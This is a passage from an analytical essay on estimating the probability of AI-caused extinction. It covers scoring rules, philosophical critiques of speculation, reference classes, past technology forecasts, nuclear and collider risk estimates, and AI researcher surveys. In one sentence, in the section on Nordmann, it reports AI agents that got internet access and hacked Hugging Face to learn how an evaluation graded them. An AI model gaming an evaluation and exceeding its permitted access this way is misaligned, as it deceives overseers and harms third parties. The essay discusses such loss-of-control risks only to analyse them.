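The average of this for p between 0 and ε is ε/4. Only a fraction ε of the questions have such a low p, so F's average advantage over all questions is ε²/4, or 0.000025. The variance of the difference between the two scores also comes to about ε²/4. To have a 95% chance of finishing ahead, F needs an expected total lead of 1.645 standard deviations:

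N × ε²/4 = 1.645 × √(N × ε²/4)

N = 1.645² × 4/ε² ≈ 108,000

Even this is wasteful, because F and G agree on 99 of every 100 questions. If all the true probabilities are below 1%, the average advantage and the variance both rise to about ε/4, and N falls to 1.645² × 4/ε, or about 1,080. The Brier score gives similar results, with an average advantage of ε³/3 and a variance of ε⁴/3 over all questions, or ε²/3 and ε³/3 when every event is rare.

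| Questions each forecaster must answer | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, probabilities from 0 to 1 (Narayanan and Kapoor) | about 10^8 | about 10^12 |
| Same questions, probabilities from 0 to 1 | 108,000 | 81,000 |
| Same questions, all probabilities below 1% | 1,080 | 810 |

The formula assumes that total scores are normally distributed. That is only a rough approximation when about five events in a thousand happen, but the order of magnitude should be right. A thousand questions is a lot, though not impossible. Someone who forecast every year whether each of the world's 190 or so countries would have a successful coup would make a thousand forecasts in about six years, although coups in neighbouring countries aren't fully independent and some countries' chances are above 1%.

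Very small probabilities are still impractical to test against outcomes. Suppose each risk in a series of comparable risks has a true chance of one in a million. About 300 questions on which nothing happens would favour that figure over 1% by 20 to 1, but it would take about 30,000 such questions to favour it as strongly over one in 10,000.

The doubt about similarity also remains. A good record on coups or bank failures shows that a forecaster doesn't exaggerate risks of that kind. The same person might still exaggerate the risk of extinction by AI, which has no past cases to study and which films may have made seem more likely.

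Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules raise estimates. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 0% for an event that then happens, so forecasters who are unsure of a probability have reason to choose the higher end of their range. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. The forecast with the best expected score is the mean, about 0.5%, which is half the higher figure but fifty times the lower one. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest in a note that the median might be closer to what people mean by a belief. But the mean is the right number for a decision that depends on expected losses, so a forecaster who reports it isn't exaggerating.

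### Older complaints about speculation

Philosophers had a similar argument about nanotechnology in the 2000s. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) criticizes ethical debates that begin with a technology that might be possible, drop the "if" along the way, and end with a consequence that demands attention now. For instance, if people could conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. Nordmann saw this reasonable conditional turn into a charge that anyone who doubts research on immortality is already complicit in murder. He considers ethical concern a scarce resource that people shouldn't waste on incredible futures while real developments need attention. He contrasts these debates with the warning that the Netherlands will be under water in a few decades if current warming continues. That warning raises questions about the present, namely whether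 the trend will continue and whether people can stop it.

A probability can help with Nordmann's problem. If a forecaster multiplies the chance of superintelligence by the chance of catastrophe given superintelligence, the "if" stays visible as a number that others can challenge. Newport (2026) challenged that number the day after the warnings from Anthropic staff in September 2026, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. Newport says that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, or whether one is possible, and that making language models larger won't be nearly enough. AI companies expect their systems to design better successors, which Newport dismisses as an idea that futurists have been peddling since the 1960s. But an old idea can still come true, and Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk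 of an AI Race* that AI coding agents already play a crucial role in building AI systems. Newport's claim that superintelligence is "many, many key technical innovations away" is also a forecast, and it needs grounds like any other.

Nordmann's examples show how hard it is to tell which futures are incredible. One was that machines might act so independently that criminal law would have to hold them responsible. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how, in 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Lawyers can argue about who was responsible, but the independent action is no longer hypothetical. Another of Nordmann's examples, indefinite human lifespans, is still hypothetical.

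In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson looks for a way to sort good speculative arguments from bad ones. He studies what he calls mere possibility arguments, in which someone claims that A can lead to B, that B would be terrible, and that people should therefore avoid A. Such an argument is sometimes a good enough reason to act. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory puts a newly finished pistol to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. He should stop if someone says it might be loaded, even though nobody has any reason to think it is. But almost any action could conceivably set off a chain of events that ends in war, so a person who followed every such argument could do nothing.

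Hansson proposes two tests. The test of alternative effects is whether an opposite outcome is at least as plausible and at least as important. For example, insect-sized flying robots might carry out attacks, but they might also gather intelligence that makes war less likely. The test of alternative causes is whether the bad outcome is just as plausible without the technology. Nanotechnology might widen global inequality, but so might any other useful technology.

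Someone who argues only that superintelligence could end humanity fails the test of alternative effects, because a superintelligence could also save humanity, perhaps from an engineered pandemic. A pessimist has to give reasons for thinking destruction more plausible than rescue, as the instrumental convergence thesis attempts to do. An optimist who argues only that superintelligence could cure every disease also has to give reasons for thinking that outcome more plausible than a harmful one.

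Hansson (2011), in *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies*, later put the tests into a five-step procedure that also involves judging how serious an argument is. An argument counts for more if the technology would be novel, if its effects would have no limits in space or time, and if it would interfere with complex systems. Superintelligence fits all three descriptions, so Hansson's method does not justify ignoring it.

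The political scientist James Fearon objects to the concept of superintelligence. In his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he doubts that anyone can usefully define something that "we cannot currently conceive of". He calls "vastly exceeds human capabilities" a placeholder for a definition. He warns that the debate could become like Calvinball, the comic-strip game in which players make up the rules as they go. For example, if someone fears that an AI will break into a country's nuclear command system, the country can cut the system off from outside networks. But someone can then suggest that the AI might brainwash the people who run the system, and Fearon admits he has no answer to that. He argues that if people may imagine any power that physics allows, the only rational policy is to destroy all such research immediately,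 by force if necessary. He would rather start by asking what a superintelligence could not do.

Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real danger. Their point is true, but Fearon had not called the threat improbable. He was writing mainly about whether advanced AI would undo nuclear deterrence, and said he had no considered view on AI systems that threaten security through their own agency.

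The definition also requires less imagination than Fearon suggests, because it describes what a superintelligence can do without specifying how. Someone in 1900 could have defined a machine that beats every human at chess without any idea of how to build one. Narayanan and Kapoor have a related worry, that intelligence can't be measured on a single scale. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that expects very fast progress, responds by citing a half-serious 2017 paper that uses the same kind of reasoning to argue that no machine can be larger than a human. Size has no single definition either, so it can be unclear whether a very long, thin snake is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a person.

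A forecaster can also give extinction a probability without imagining every route to it, since people will either go extinct or not. Fearon's point does count against estimates that add up known routes. These leave out any route nobody has thought of, so they will tend to be too low unless the forecaster adjusts for that.

### Uncertainty in both directions

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (August 2024), Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus replied to Narayanan and Kapoor. She argues that people forecast the future whether or not they use numbers, and that words like "negligible" mean different things to different readers. Probabilities can also be informative about events with no obvious precedent. In December 2021, Metaculus users gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. They had raised it to 70% by 11 February 2022, two days after Al Jazeera published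 an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine", and Russia invaded on 24 February.

This is a good defence of forecasting, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already accepted most of it. They largely agree that people can give probabilities to unique events, and they think forecasting works well in geopolitics, where forecasters can learn from past crises and soon find out whether they were right. They object to forecasts of extinction by AI because forecasters have no comparable past cases to learn from and can't quickly check their predictions.

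Hickman also thinks numbers help people explain what would change their minds. In one example, a sceptic puts the risk of extinction by AI at one in a million. The sceptic sees a 1% chance that a cyberattack using AI will shut down the US power grid for a day, and would raise their estimate of the extinction risk to one in a thousand if that happened. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of the attack multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand risk afterwards already gives one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's original estimate. The mistake helps Hickman's case, since nobody could have caught it if the sceptic had only said "very unlikely" and "more worried".

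Hickman's most useful suggestion is to keep track of who is repeatedly wrong about AI in the short run. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasters who predict AI milestones well will probably continue to do so, provided the milestones are meaningful. In 2024, Metaculus users gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted the figure but thought it mattered little, because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams. A record on better milestones would be some evidence of when superintelligence might arrive, but much weaker evidence of whether people could control it, which is the question forecasters most need help with.

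A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked whether uncertainty doesn't count against low estimates of the risk as well as high ones. The essay does lean against restrictions and high estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor make their own judgement about probabilities when they write that restrictions on AI development are "likely to increase x-risk". When Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her own 15% estimate optimistic, they said it was about a thousand times higher than anything they would call techno-optimist, which puts their limit at around 0.015%. It is hard to see how anyone could have good enough grounds for an estimate of 0.01% if nobody has them for 10%.

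Ignorance does not justify a figure somewhere in the middle either. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and is asked how likely a huge eruption at Yellowstone is within 50 years. He says 5% because he wants to be humble. The scientific estimate is about one in 14,000, so his answer is about 700 times too high. Someone who gives a 5% chance of extinction by AI only because 1% sounds overconfident is making the same mistake.

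The AI Futures Project worries more about the opposite error, in which people are very uncertain about a danger but act as if they were sure of being safe. In early March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps on the new coronavirus. One extrapolated its rapid growth, while the other pointed out that very bad outcomes are rare and that the extrapolation relied on unproven assumptions. People who wanted proof before acting waited too long. The AI Futures Project concedes that other scares, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, came to nothing.

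### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor have restated their argument since 2024. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call a risk "speculative" if nobody knows whether its true size is zero and further research might settle the question. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave it a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then settled the matter. Narayanan and Kapoor also count catastrophic misalignment as speculative, but they exclude nuclear war because more observation is unlikely to resolve the uncertainty about it.

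The AI Futures Project replies that the probability of nuclear war is no easier to estimate. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 below 16%, and another quarter put it above 40%. The asteroid is also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, because astronomers based their 2% on precise measurements and a good model. A risk can therefore be speculative in this sense and still have a well-founded probability, so the case against p(doom) has to rest on the lack of such a model.

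Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) stress in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" doesn't mean predictable. In a September 2026 essay on the Hugging Face hack and similar incidents, they look for a middle ground between cybersecurity specialists and the AI safety community, which has largely treated the incidents as a crisis for alignment.

Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate existential risk. In answer to the charge that this is one-sided, they argue that people who use high estimates to justify limits on freedom must defend those estimates, including against the suspicion of upward bias. They would want low estimates examined just as closely if people one day used them to argue for restrictions.

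Narayanan and Kapoor's rule is reasonable for a liberal government, but it only decides who wins when neither side can prove its case, and it doesn't reduce the risk. It also treats a company's freedom to build as the starting point. Liberals usually let people risk their own lives, but ask more of them when they endanger others. A company that trains a superintelligence may endanger billions of people who never agreed to it, and they could just as fairly demand that the company show the system is safe. Rendall and colleagues come close to this view when they argue that so much is at stake that even someone who thinks the danger is probably unfounded would be foolish to ignore it. Some policies also avoid the question of who must prove their case. A government can fund research on whether AI systems can escape control without restricting anyone's freedom to build them, so even under Narayanan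 and Kapoor's rule it could begin without an agreed probability.

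## Comparison with past technologies and past catastrophes

Narayanan and Kapoor think no reference class resembles superintelligence closely enough to yield a probability. A forecaster can still get a number by picking a class and using its frequency, but several classes look reasonable and lead to very different numbers.

### Three classes, three answers

A raw frequency is misleading when there are few cases and they all went the same way. A coin that lands heads three times out of three is probably not certain to land heads again. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a correction in the eighteenth century. If an event happened in s of n cases, its probability in the next case is

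(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The formula follows from assuming that every possible underlying frequency is equally likely before any cases are observed. It gives a probability of heads of 1/2 for a coin that has never been tossed, and 4/5 for a coin that has landed heads in all three of its tosses.

A forecaster who treats *Homo sapiens* as an ordinary mammal would put its chance of dying out in any one century at about 0.01%, because a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, or 10,000 centuries. This rate comes directly from the fossil record, so the forecaster doesn't need Laplace's rule to estimate it.

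Another forecaster might group superintelligence with earlier inventions. The economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar listed 24 general-purpose technologies, which spread through an economy and transform it, from the domestication of plants to electricity and the internet. None has wiped out humanity, so the rule gives a 1/26 chance that superintelligence will.

A pessimist might compare superintelligence to a more capable species. At least four other kinds of human lived at the same time as *Homo sapiens*: the Neanderthals, the Denisovans, and the small humans of Flores and Luzon. All four are extinct, so the rule of succession gives a 5/6 probability of extinction. Adding *Homo erectus*, which survived on Java until about 110,000 years ago, raises this to 6/7.

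| Reference class | Cases | Extinctions | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammal species | (rate from fossils) | (rate from fossils) | 0.01% per century |
| General-purpose technologies | 24 | 0 | 3.8% per technology |
| Other human species | 4 | 4 | 83% per species |

These illustrations should not be used as estimates. They measure different things. The mammal figure covers one century of natural hazards, while the other human species disappeared over tens of thousands of years.

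The technology figure depends heavily on how many separate technologies the list counts. A historian who counted 240 inventions over the same period would get 1/242, or 0.4%. The statistician Harold Jeffreys later preferred a starting assumption that amounts to adding a half where Laplace added one, which cuts the figure for 24 technologies to 2%. The count would also be zero however dangerous the technologies were, because only survivors could draw up the list.

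The comparison with other human species has a similar flaw, since only members of a surviving species can make it. Researchers still argue about how far *Homo sapiens* caused their extinctions. Climate and small populations may have contributed, and some of the groups partly merged with *Homo sapiens*. People with ancestry outside Africa get about 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals.

Facts about the past do not settle which reference class is right. Superintelligence would be a technology, but unlike a steam engine, it could make plans. It might also become a rival to humans, as *Homo sapiens* was to Neanderthals, except that humans would design it and choose when to switch it on. The right class depends on whether a superintelligence would remain a tool, which is what optimists and pessimists disagree about.

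A forecaster who combines the classes still has to make up a weight for each, and the estimate depends almost entirely on those weights. Giving the technologies 90% of the weight and the other humans 10% produces an estimate of about 12%. Raising the weight on the other humans to 30% increases the estimate to about 28%.

### The record of long-range technology forecasts

If people foresaw the effects of earlier inventions decades ahead, that would be a reason to take forecasts about superintelligence more seriously.

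In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright had eight specialists grade the list on a five-point scale. A forecast passed if its average grade was at least "Okay", meaning a good prediction that had come true. About 45 passed. The list correctly predicted widespread business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes, but wrongly predicted human hibernation for months and the use of nuclear explosives in mining.

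Kahn and Wiener gave no probabilities for the 100 innovations on their main list, but Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, infers roughly what they believed. Kahn and Wiener also printed a list of "less likely" innovations and were willing to bet on some of them at five-to-one odds, which implies a probability of 83%. They must therefore have thought the innovations on the main list were even more likely. If so, they were far more overconfident than untrained people usually are when answering general knowledge questions.

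Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with half or fewer in every other field. Albright's explanation is that costs were already falling steadily in 1967 and capabilities rising, so forecasters could extend the trends. This is encouraging for people who predict the arrival of more capable AI from trends in computing.

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) checked Americans' predictions from that period and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions about a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, and specialists in a field did no better than other people. This record is discouraging for anyone predicting the consequences of superintelligence. But predictions that things would stay the same were no more accurate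 than predictions of change, so the record doesn't support expecting superintelligence to make little difference.

The largest check of long-range forecasts across several fields is by Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, who took them from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. Each looked at least ten years ahead. A forecast succeeded if the event came within 30% of the predicted interval, so a prediction made in 1980 for 2000 could miss by six years either way. Of the 435 forecasts that Mullins could check, 152 succeeded, or 35%. Economic forecasts did worst, at 18%. The results also varied with how the forecasters had worked:

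| Method | Forecasts checked | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Extending numerical trends | 80 | 48% |
| Extending trends by judgement | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Asking experts | 61 | 16% |

Mullins concludes that every method beat an uninformed guess, which would succeed 21% of the time, but this doesn't follow for experts. The statistical test could only identify methods that were clearly worse than guessing, and Mullins took the failure to find any as proof that all were better. However, the table is only weak evidence against experts, because all but one of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report.

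An earlier study by the same group, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen and numerical methods were best at predicting when. It also found that longer-range forecasts were less accurate, whereas Mullins found no difference between forecasts of ten years and those of more than twenty. Both studies report that predicted events came early about as often as late. But Mullins could measure this only for the 236 forecasts whose events had happened, so the even split leaves out the most overoptimistic forecasts, those whose events never happened.

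Luke Muehlhauser commissioned the Mullins study for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and afterwards doubted that much could be learned from such records. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) gives vague wording as one of the main reasons. A 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 is easy to score. A 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 is harder, because a judge could reasonably count a chess computer or insist on something far more capable. Another forecast predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991, which came true early if that meant thousands of users and decades late if it meant billions. Predictions that AI will "transform society" or that people will "lose control" will be just as hard to score unless forecasters say what would count.

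The measured accuracy of Japan's official technology surveys depends heavily on how partial successes are counted. About every five years since 1970, the government has asked large panels of experts when various advances will happen. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) reports that about 20 years after the 1991 survey, 10% of its topics had come about fully and another 58% partly. Counting the partial successes raises the experts' success rate from 10% to 68%.

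A 2026 review of the transport questions in these surveys found that about a quarter of 647 forecasts came true, according to HSE University's *HSE Experts Reveal Low Accuracy of Technology Forecasts in Transportation*. The surveys use the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. Accuracy fell from 26.4% in the first round to 23.4% in the second, although the second round is meant to improve the forecasts. The researchers suspect that feedback pushes people with unusual but correct views towards the majority.

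Even when people agree on how past predictions scored, they disagree about whether the scores are good. Karnofsky (2022), in *The track record of futurists seems fine*, reports a check of predictions from the non-fiction of three science-fiction writers. Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke got about half right and Robert Heinlein about 35%. Karnofsky considers this respectable for people who were mostly guessing, and expects careful work on AI to do better. The programmer Dan Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, scored another set of futurists much more harshly, giving the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. Neither compares the scores with a benchmark, such as what an ordinary educated person would have predicted at the time, so a 50% record could reflect real foresight or a lot of easy predictions.

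At most, this record is a reason to believe a confident prediction about what a superintelligence will do in 2045 less than its author does, whether it predicts good or bad outcomes. None of the reviews provides a probability of catastrophe.

### Experts who had to estimate a new danger

Scientists have occasionally had to judge whether something nobody had tried before would cause a disaster. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on the American atomic bomb, raised the possibility that the bomb's heat would fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction would spread and burn the whole atmosphere. His colleague Hans Bethe soon calculated that this would not happen.

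Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere in a 1946 report. They deliberately assumed that nitrogen reacts much more readily than they had reason to expect, and still found that energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. At the narrowest margin, losses were about 1.6 times gains, at temperatures well beyond what the bombs of the time could produce. The novelist Pearl Buck later wrote that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have stopped if the chance of disaster had exceeded three in a million, but the report contains no such probability. Its argument is strong because the comparison of energy losses and gains covers every way the fire could spread.

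The physicists might still have left something out. In 1954 their successors, some of the best-informed people in the world, tested a hydrogen bomb that they expected to yield about six megatons. It yielded fifteen, 2.5 times as much, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would contribute almost nothing.

A nuclear power station can fail in thousands of ways, so a single comparison can't cover its risks. The Reactor Safety Study, which a team under the engineer Norman Rasmussen completed for the US government in 1975, traced chains of failures through pumps, valves and operators and added up their probabilities. It estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). In 1978 an independent review concluded that the team had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission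 withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. At the study's rate, about one core should have melted in that time, but at least five have: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. If the melts were independent, the chance of five or more would be about 0.4%. But one tsunami knocked out the backup power for all three Fukushima reactors. If those melts count as one accident, there have been three accidents, and the chance of at least that many is about 8%. Rasmussen's team had also studied American designs, which were very different from Chernobyl's. American reactors have run for about 5,000 reactor-years with one such accident, and the study's rate gives a 22% chance of at least one. The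 estimate was probably too low, perhaps by a factor of three to five, but it was not absurd. The team had identified small leaks and operator error, which together caused the Three Mile Island accident, as major sources of risk.

Before a new particle collider opened at Brookhaven, New York, in 2000, physicists considered whether it could destroy the planet by creating "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert everything they touched into the same kind of matter. They thought this unlikely mainly because cosmic rays had been producing similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. When the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva raised similar fears in 2008, a safety group calculated that cosmic rays hitting Earth had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 of the collider's experimental programmes.

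Earth's survival under cosmic rays is weaker evidence that particle colliders are safe than it seems, because nobody would have been left to observe Earth's destruction. The Moon's survival is better evidence, since people on Earth might well have outlived the Moon. Cosmic-ray collisions also differ from those in a collider, because their products usually fly off at great speed, whereas a collider could make slow ones that stay on Earth. For tiny black holes, the most worrying case, physicists therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which still exist even though they are dense enough to stop fast particles.

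The physicist Adrian Kent criticised the early assessments in 2000 and returned to them in 2026. One had given an upper limit of one in 50,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth. In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, Kent (2026) points out that at this limit the expected loss is about 100,000 living people, or very roughly 10¹³ lives if future generations count. The true risk may have been zero, but few people would approve an experiment on the ground that it would kill no more than 100,000 people on average. Kent recalls that colleagues resisted even the elementary point that a risk must be weighed by its impact as well as its probability. Like Hansson, Kent also warns against letting every tiny chance of disaster dictate what people do.

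### Extrapolating from small events to large ones

Asteroids are the clearest case of a well-founded estimate. An object about 20 metres across, like the one that exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia in 2013, reaches the Earth every 50 to 100 years, and one a kilometre across about every 500,000 years. Between these sizes the frequency falls along a fairly smooth curve, and craters on the Moon provide a separate check. Astronomers don't have to rely on the curve for the most dangerous asteroids, those wider than a kilometre, because they have found more than 95% of the nearby ones and calculated that none of these will hit the Earth in the next century.

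Without such checks, extrapolation can go badly wrong. For example, titotal extrapolates from a dataset of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. The number of deaths follows a power law, which means that each tenfold rise in deaths makes an attack rarer by a constant factor. Extending this pattern to an attack that kills everyone gives a three in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism within 50 years, but titotal advises readers not to take that estimate seriously. The data span about three factors of ten in deaths, and the extrapolation extends the range by another seven. Over that distance, changing the power law's exponent by 0.1 changes the estimate by a factor of five. The measured exponent varied between 1.5 and 3 during the period, enough to change the estimate by a factor of about 30 billion.

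Extrapolating from small disasters to large ones would be less reliable for AI. titotal notes that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend, and that any trend would describe only present systems. A small asteroid is made of much the same material as a large one and obeys the same laws of motion, but a chatbot that gives fatal advice may have little in common with a superintelligence that seeks control.

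Superintelligence also lacks the other things that made these estimates possible. Physicists could calculate whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere because they knew that a fire spreads only if it produces more energy than it loses. No one has found a comparable threshold that a machine would have to cross before it could escape control. Engineers could list the ways a reactor might fail, though they missed some. A superintelligence, unlike a pump, might look for the failures its designers missed. Reactor estimates also improved because engineers could study several core melts, but people might get no second attempt after losing control of a superintelligence.

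Physicists could assess the risks of particle colliders partly because cosmic rays had already produced similar collisions many times. The closest precedent for superintelligence is the appearance of *Homo sapiens* among other human species, after which the others went extinct. But this is a single case, and those species could not influence what *Homo sapiens* would be like, whereas the people building AI hope to influence what superintelligence will be like.

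## Surveys of experts

Forecasters who find no past case similar enough to superintelligence can still ask the people who know the technology best. Headlines about AI researchers seeing a 5% chance of human extinction mostly come from an October 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 people who had published the year before in one of six leading AI conferences or journals.

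### Four questions about one catastrophe

Participants had to assume that there will one day be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then assigned probabilities totaling 100% to five long-run outcomes for humanity, as Müller and Bostrom's respondents had done. Most also answered one of three more direct questions, assigned at random.

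| What participants estimated | Answers | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| The same, because humans can't control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |

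Extinction through loss of control of AI can't be more likely than extinction by AI from any cause, because it is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Yet its median estimate was twice as high, at 10% rather than 5%. Different people answered the two questions. 51% of those asked about loss of control answered 10% or more, compared with 47% of those asked about any cause, and a difference that small between groups of this size could be due to chance. It can double the median only because people answer in round numbers and few choose anything between 5% and 10%.

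The mean estimate was 9% for the "extremely bad" outcome in the five-way question and 16.2% for the direct question about extinction or disempowerment. One would expect the first figure to be higher, because the five-way question assumes that machines better than people at everything already exist, and "extremely bad" covers at least as much as extinction. A likely reason is what psychologists call partition dependence, in which people start from an even split among the options and adjust too little. An even split gives each option 20% when there are five and 50% when the question is yes or no.

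Answers about timing varied even more. Participants gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116, although occupations consist of tasks. Grace and colleagues accept that even the average of many answers may not be accurate when small changes in wording shift the answers this much.

### Why the mean is three times the median

The direct question had a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%, according to Kauk (2026) in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. Ten hypothetical answers show how one high answer can raise the mean without changing the median: 0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 16.3%. Without the 80% answer, the median is still 5%, but the mean falls to 9.2%.

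The median better describes what a typical researcher thinks, and a few careless or provocative answers can't move it far. The mean suits decisions that depend on expected losses, but it gives a hasty answer the same weight as one considered for years.

The sample is large enough to measure average opinion precisely. The answers had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, so the standard error of the mean is 23/√1,321, or about 0.6 points. Surveying ten times as many researchers would reduce that error further but would not make the average a more accurate estimate of the true risk.

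### Who replies

About 15% of the researchers with working email addresses took part. To avoid hearing only from worried people, Grace and colleagues offered $50 and described the subject vaguely as the future of AI progress. They also compared random samples of 369 people who had replied and 589 who hadn't. The share of people working in industry was 61% as large among those who replied as among those who didn't. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average invitee. Most such traits had little connection with the answers. Only 10.3% of participants said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, so committed campaigners can't have made up most of the sample.

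These checks compare careers and backgrounds, so they don't show what the 85% who didn't respond believe about extinction. On the direct question, 47% of participants answered 10% or more. The share among everyone invited could range from 7%, if no nonrespondents would have given such an answer, to 92%, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is plausible, but if nonrespondents were half as likely as participants to give such an answer, the share would be 27%.

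Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes several critics. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part, objecting that some of them force people to assume that high-level machine intelligence will arrive. The five-way question does assume this, but the direct questions don't, and they drew higher estimates. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, who didn't reply to the survey, suspected that junior researchers with less email were more likely to answer. The citation figures support her suspicion, but this seems to have had little effect on the results. Among participants with at least 1,000 citations, 59% gave the extremely bad outcome a chance of 5% or more, compared with 58% of all participants.

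Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the survey and regretted it, because the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Katja Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask about it. Her defence is reasonable for a study of opinion, but van Erven's complaint matters more to anyone using the 5% as a forecast, since participants didn't have to give reasons for their answers.

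### Asking what worries researchers most

In the summer of 2024, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London surveyed AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). They invited 99,516 people who had written AI preprints and analysed 4,260 completed surveys, about 4% of the number invited. To find out what researchers would bring up themselves, they included the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted 3,718 replies into 51 categories.

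Respondents named malicious use most often (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Fewer named existential risk (3.4%) than hype (5.1%). O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers see AI as a normal technology in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense.

The ranking depends partly on how finely the team sorted the replies. They counted alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately from existential risk. With existential risk, these categories add up to as much as 12% of replies, though some replies may be counted more than once. Merging related categories would still not put extinction first, because a combined category for malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use would include nearly 25% of replies.

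In the 2023 survey, the spread of false information drew the most concern of eleven scenarios, with 86% of those asked calling it a substantial or extreme concern. A majority of participants also gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. A researcher can sincerely give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, because people tend to worry about what is near, likely and within their power to change.

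The London survey suggests that few researchers had extinction foremost in mind in 2024, but it doesn't show that 97% of them dismiss the possibility. An open question also avoids suggesting extinction to respondents. When a survey asks for its probability, a person who has never considered it may type 5% because the form requires a number and zero sounds reckless.

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term they left undefined, is inevitable. About half of the researchers agreed that it is. Of those who agreed, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Some researchers may therefore be unworried because they doubt that very capable machines will arrive, rather than because they are confident that people could control them.

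### People who study the risks

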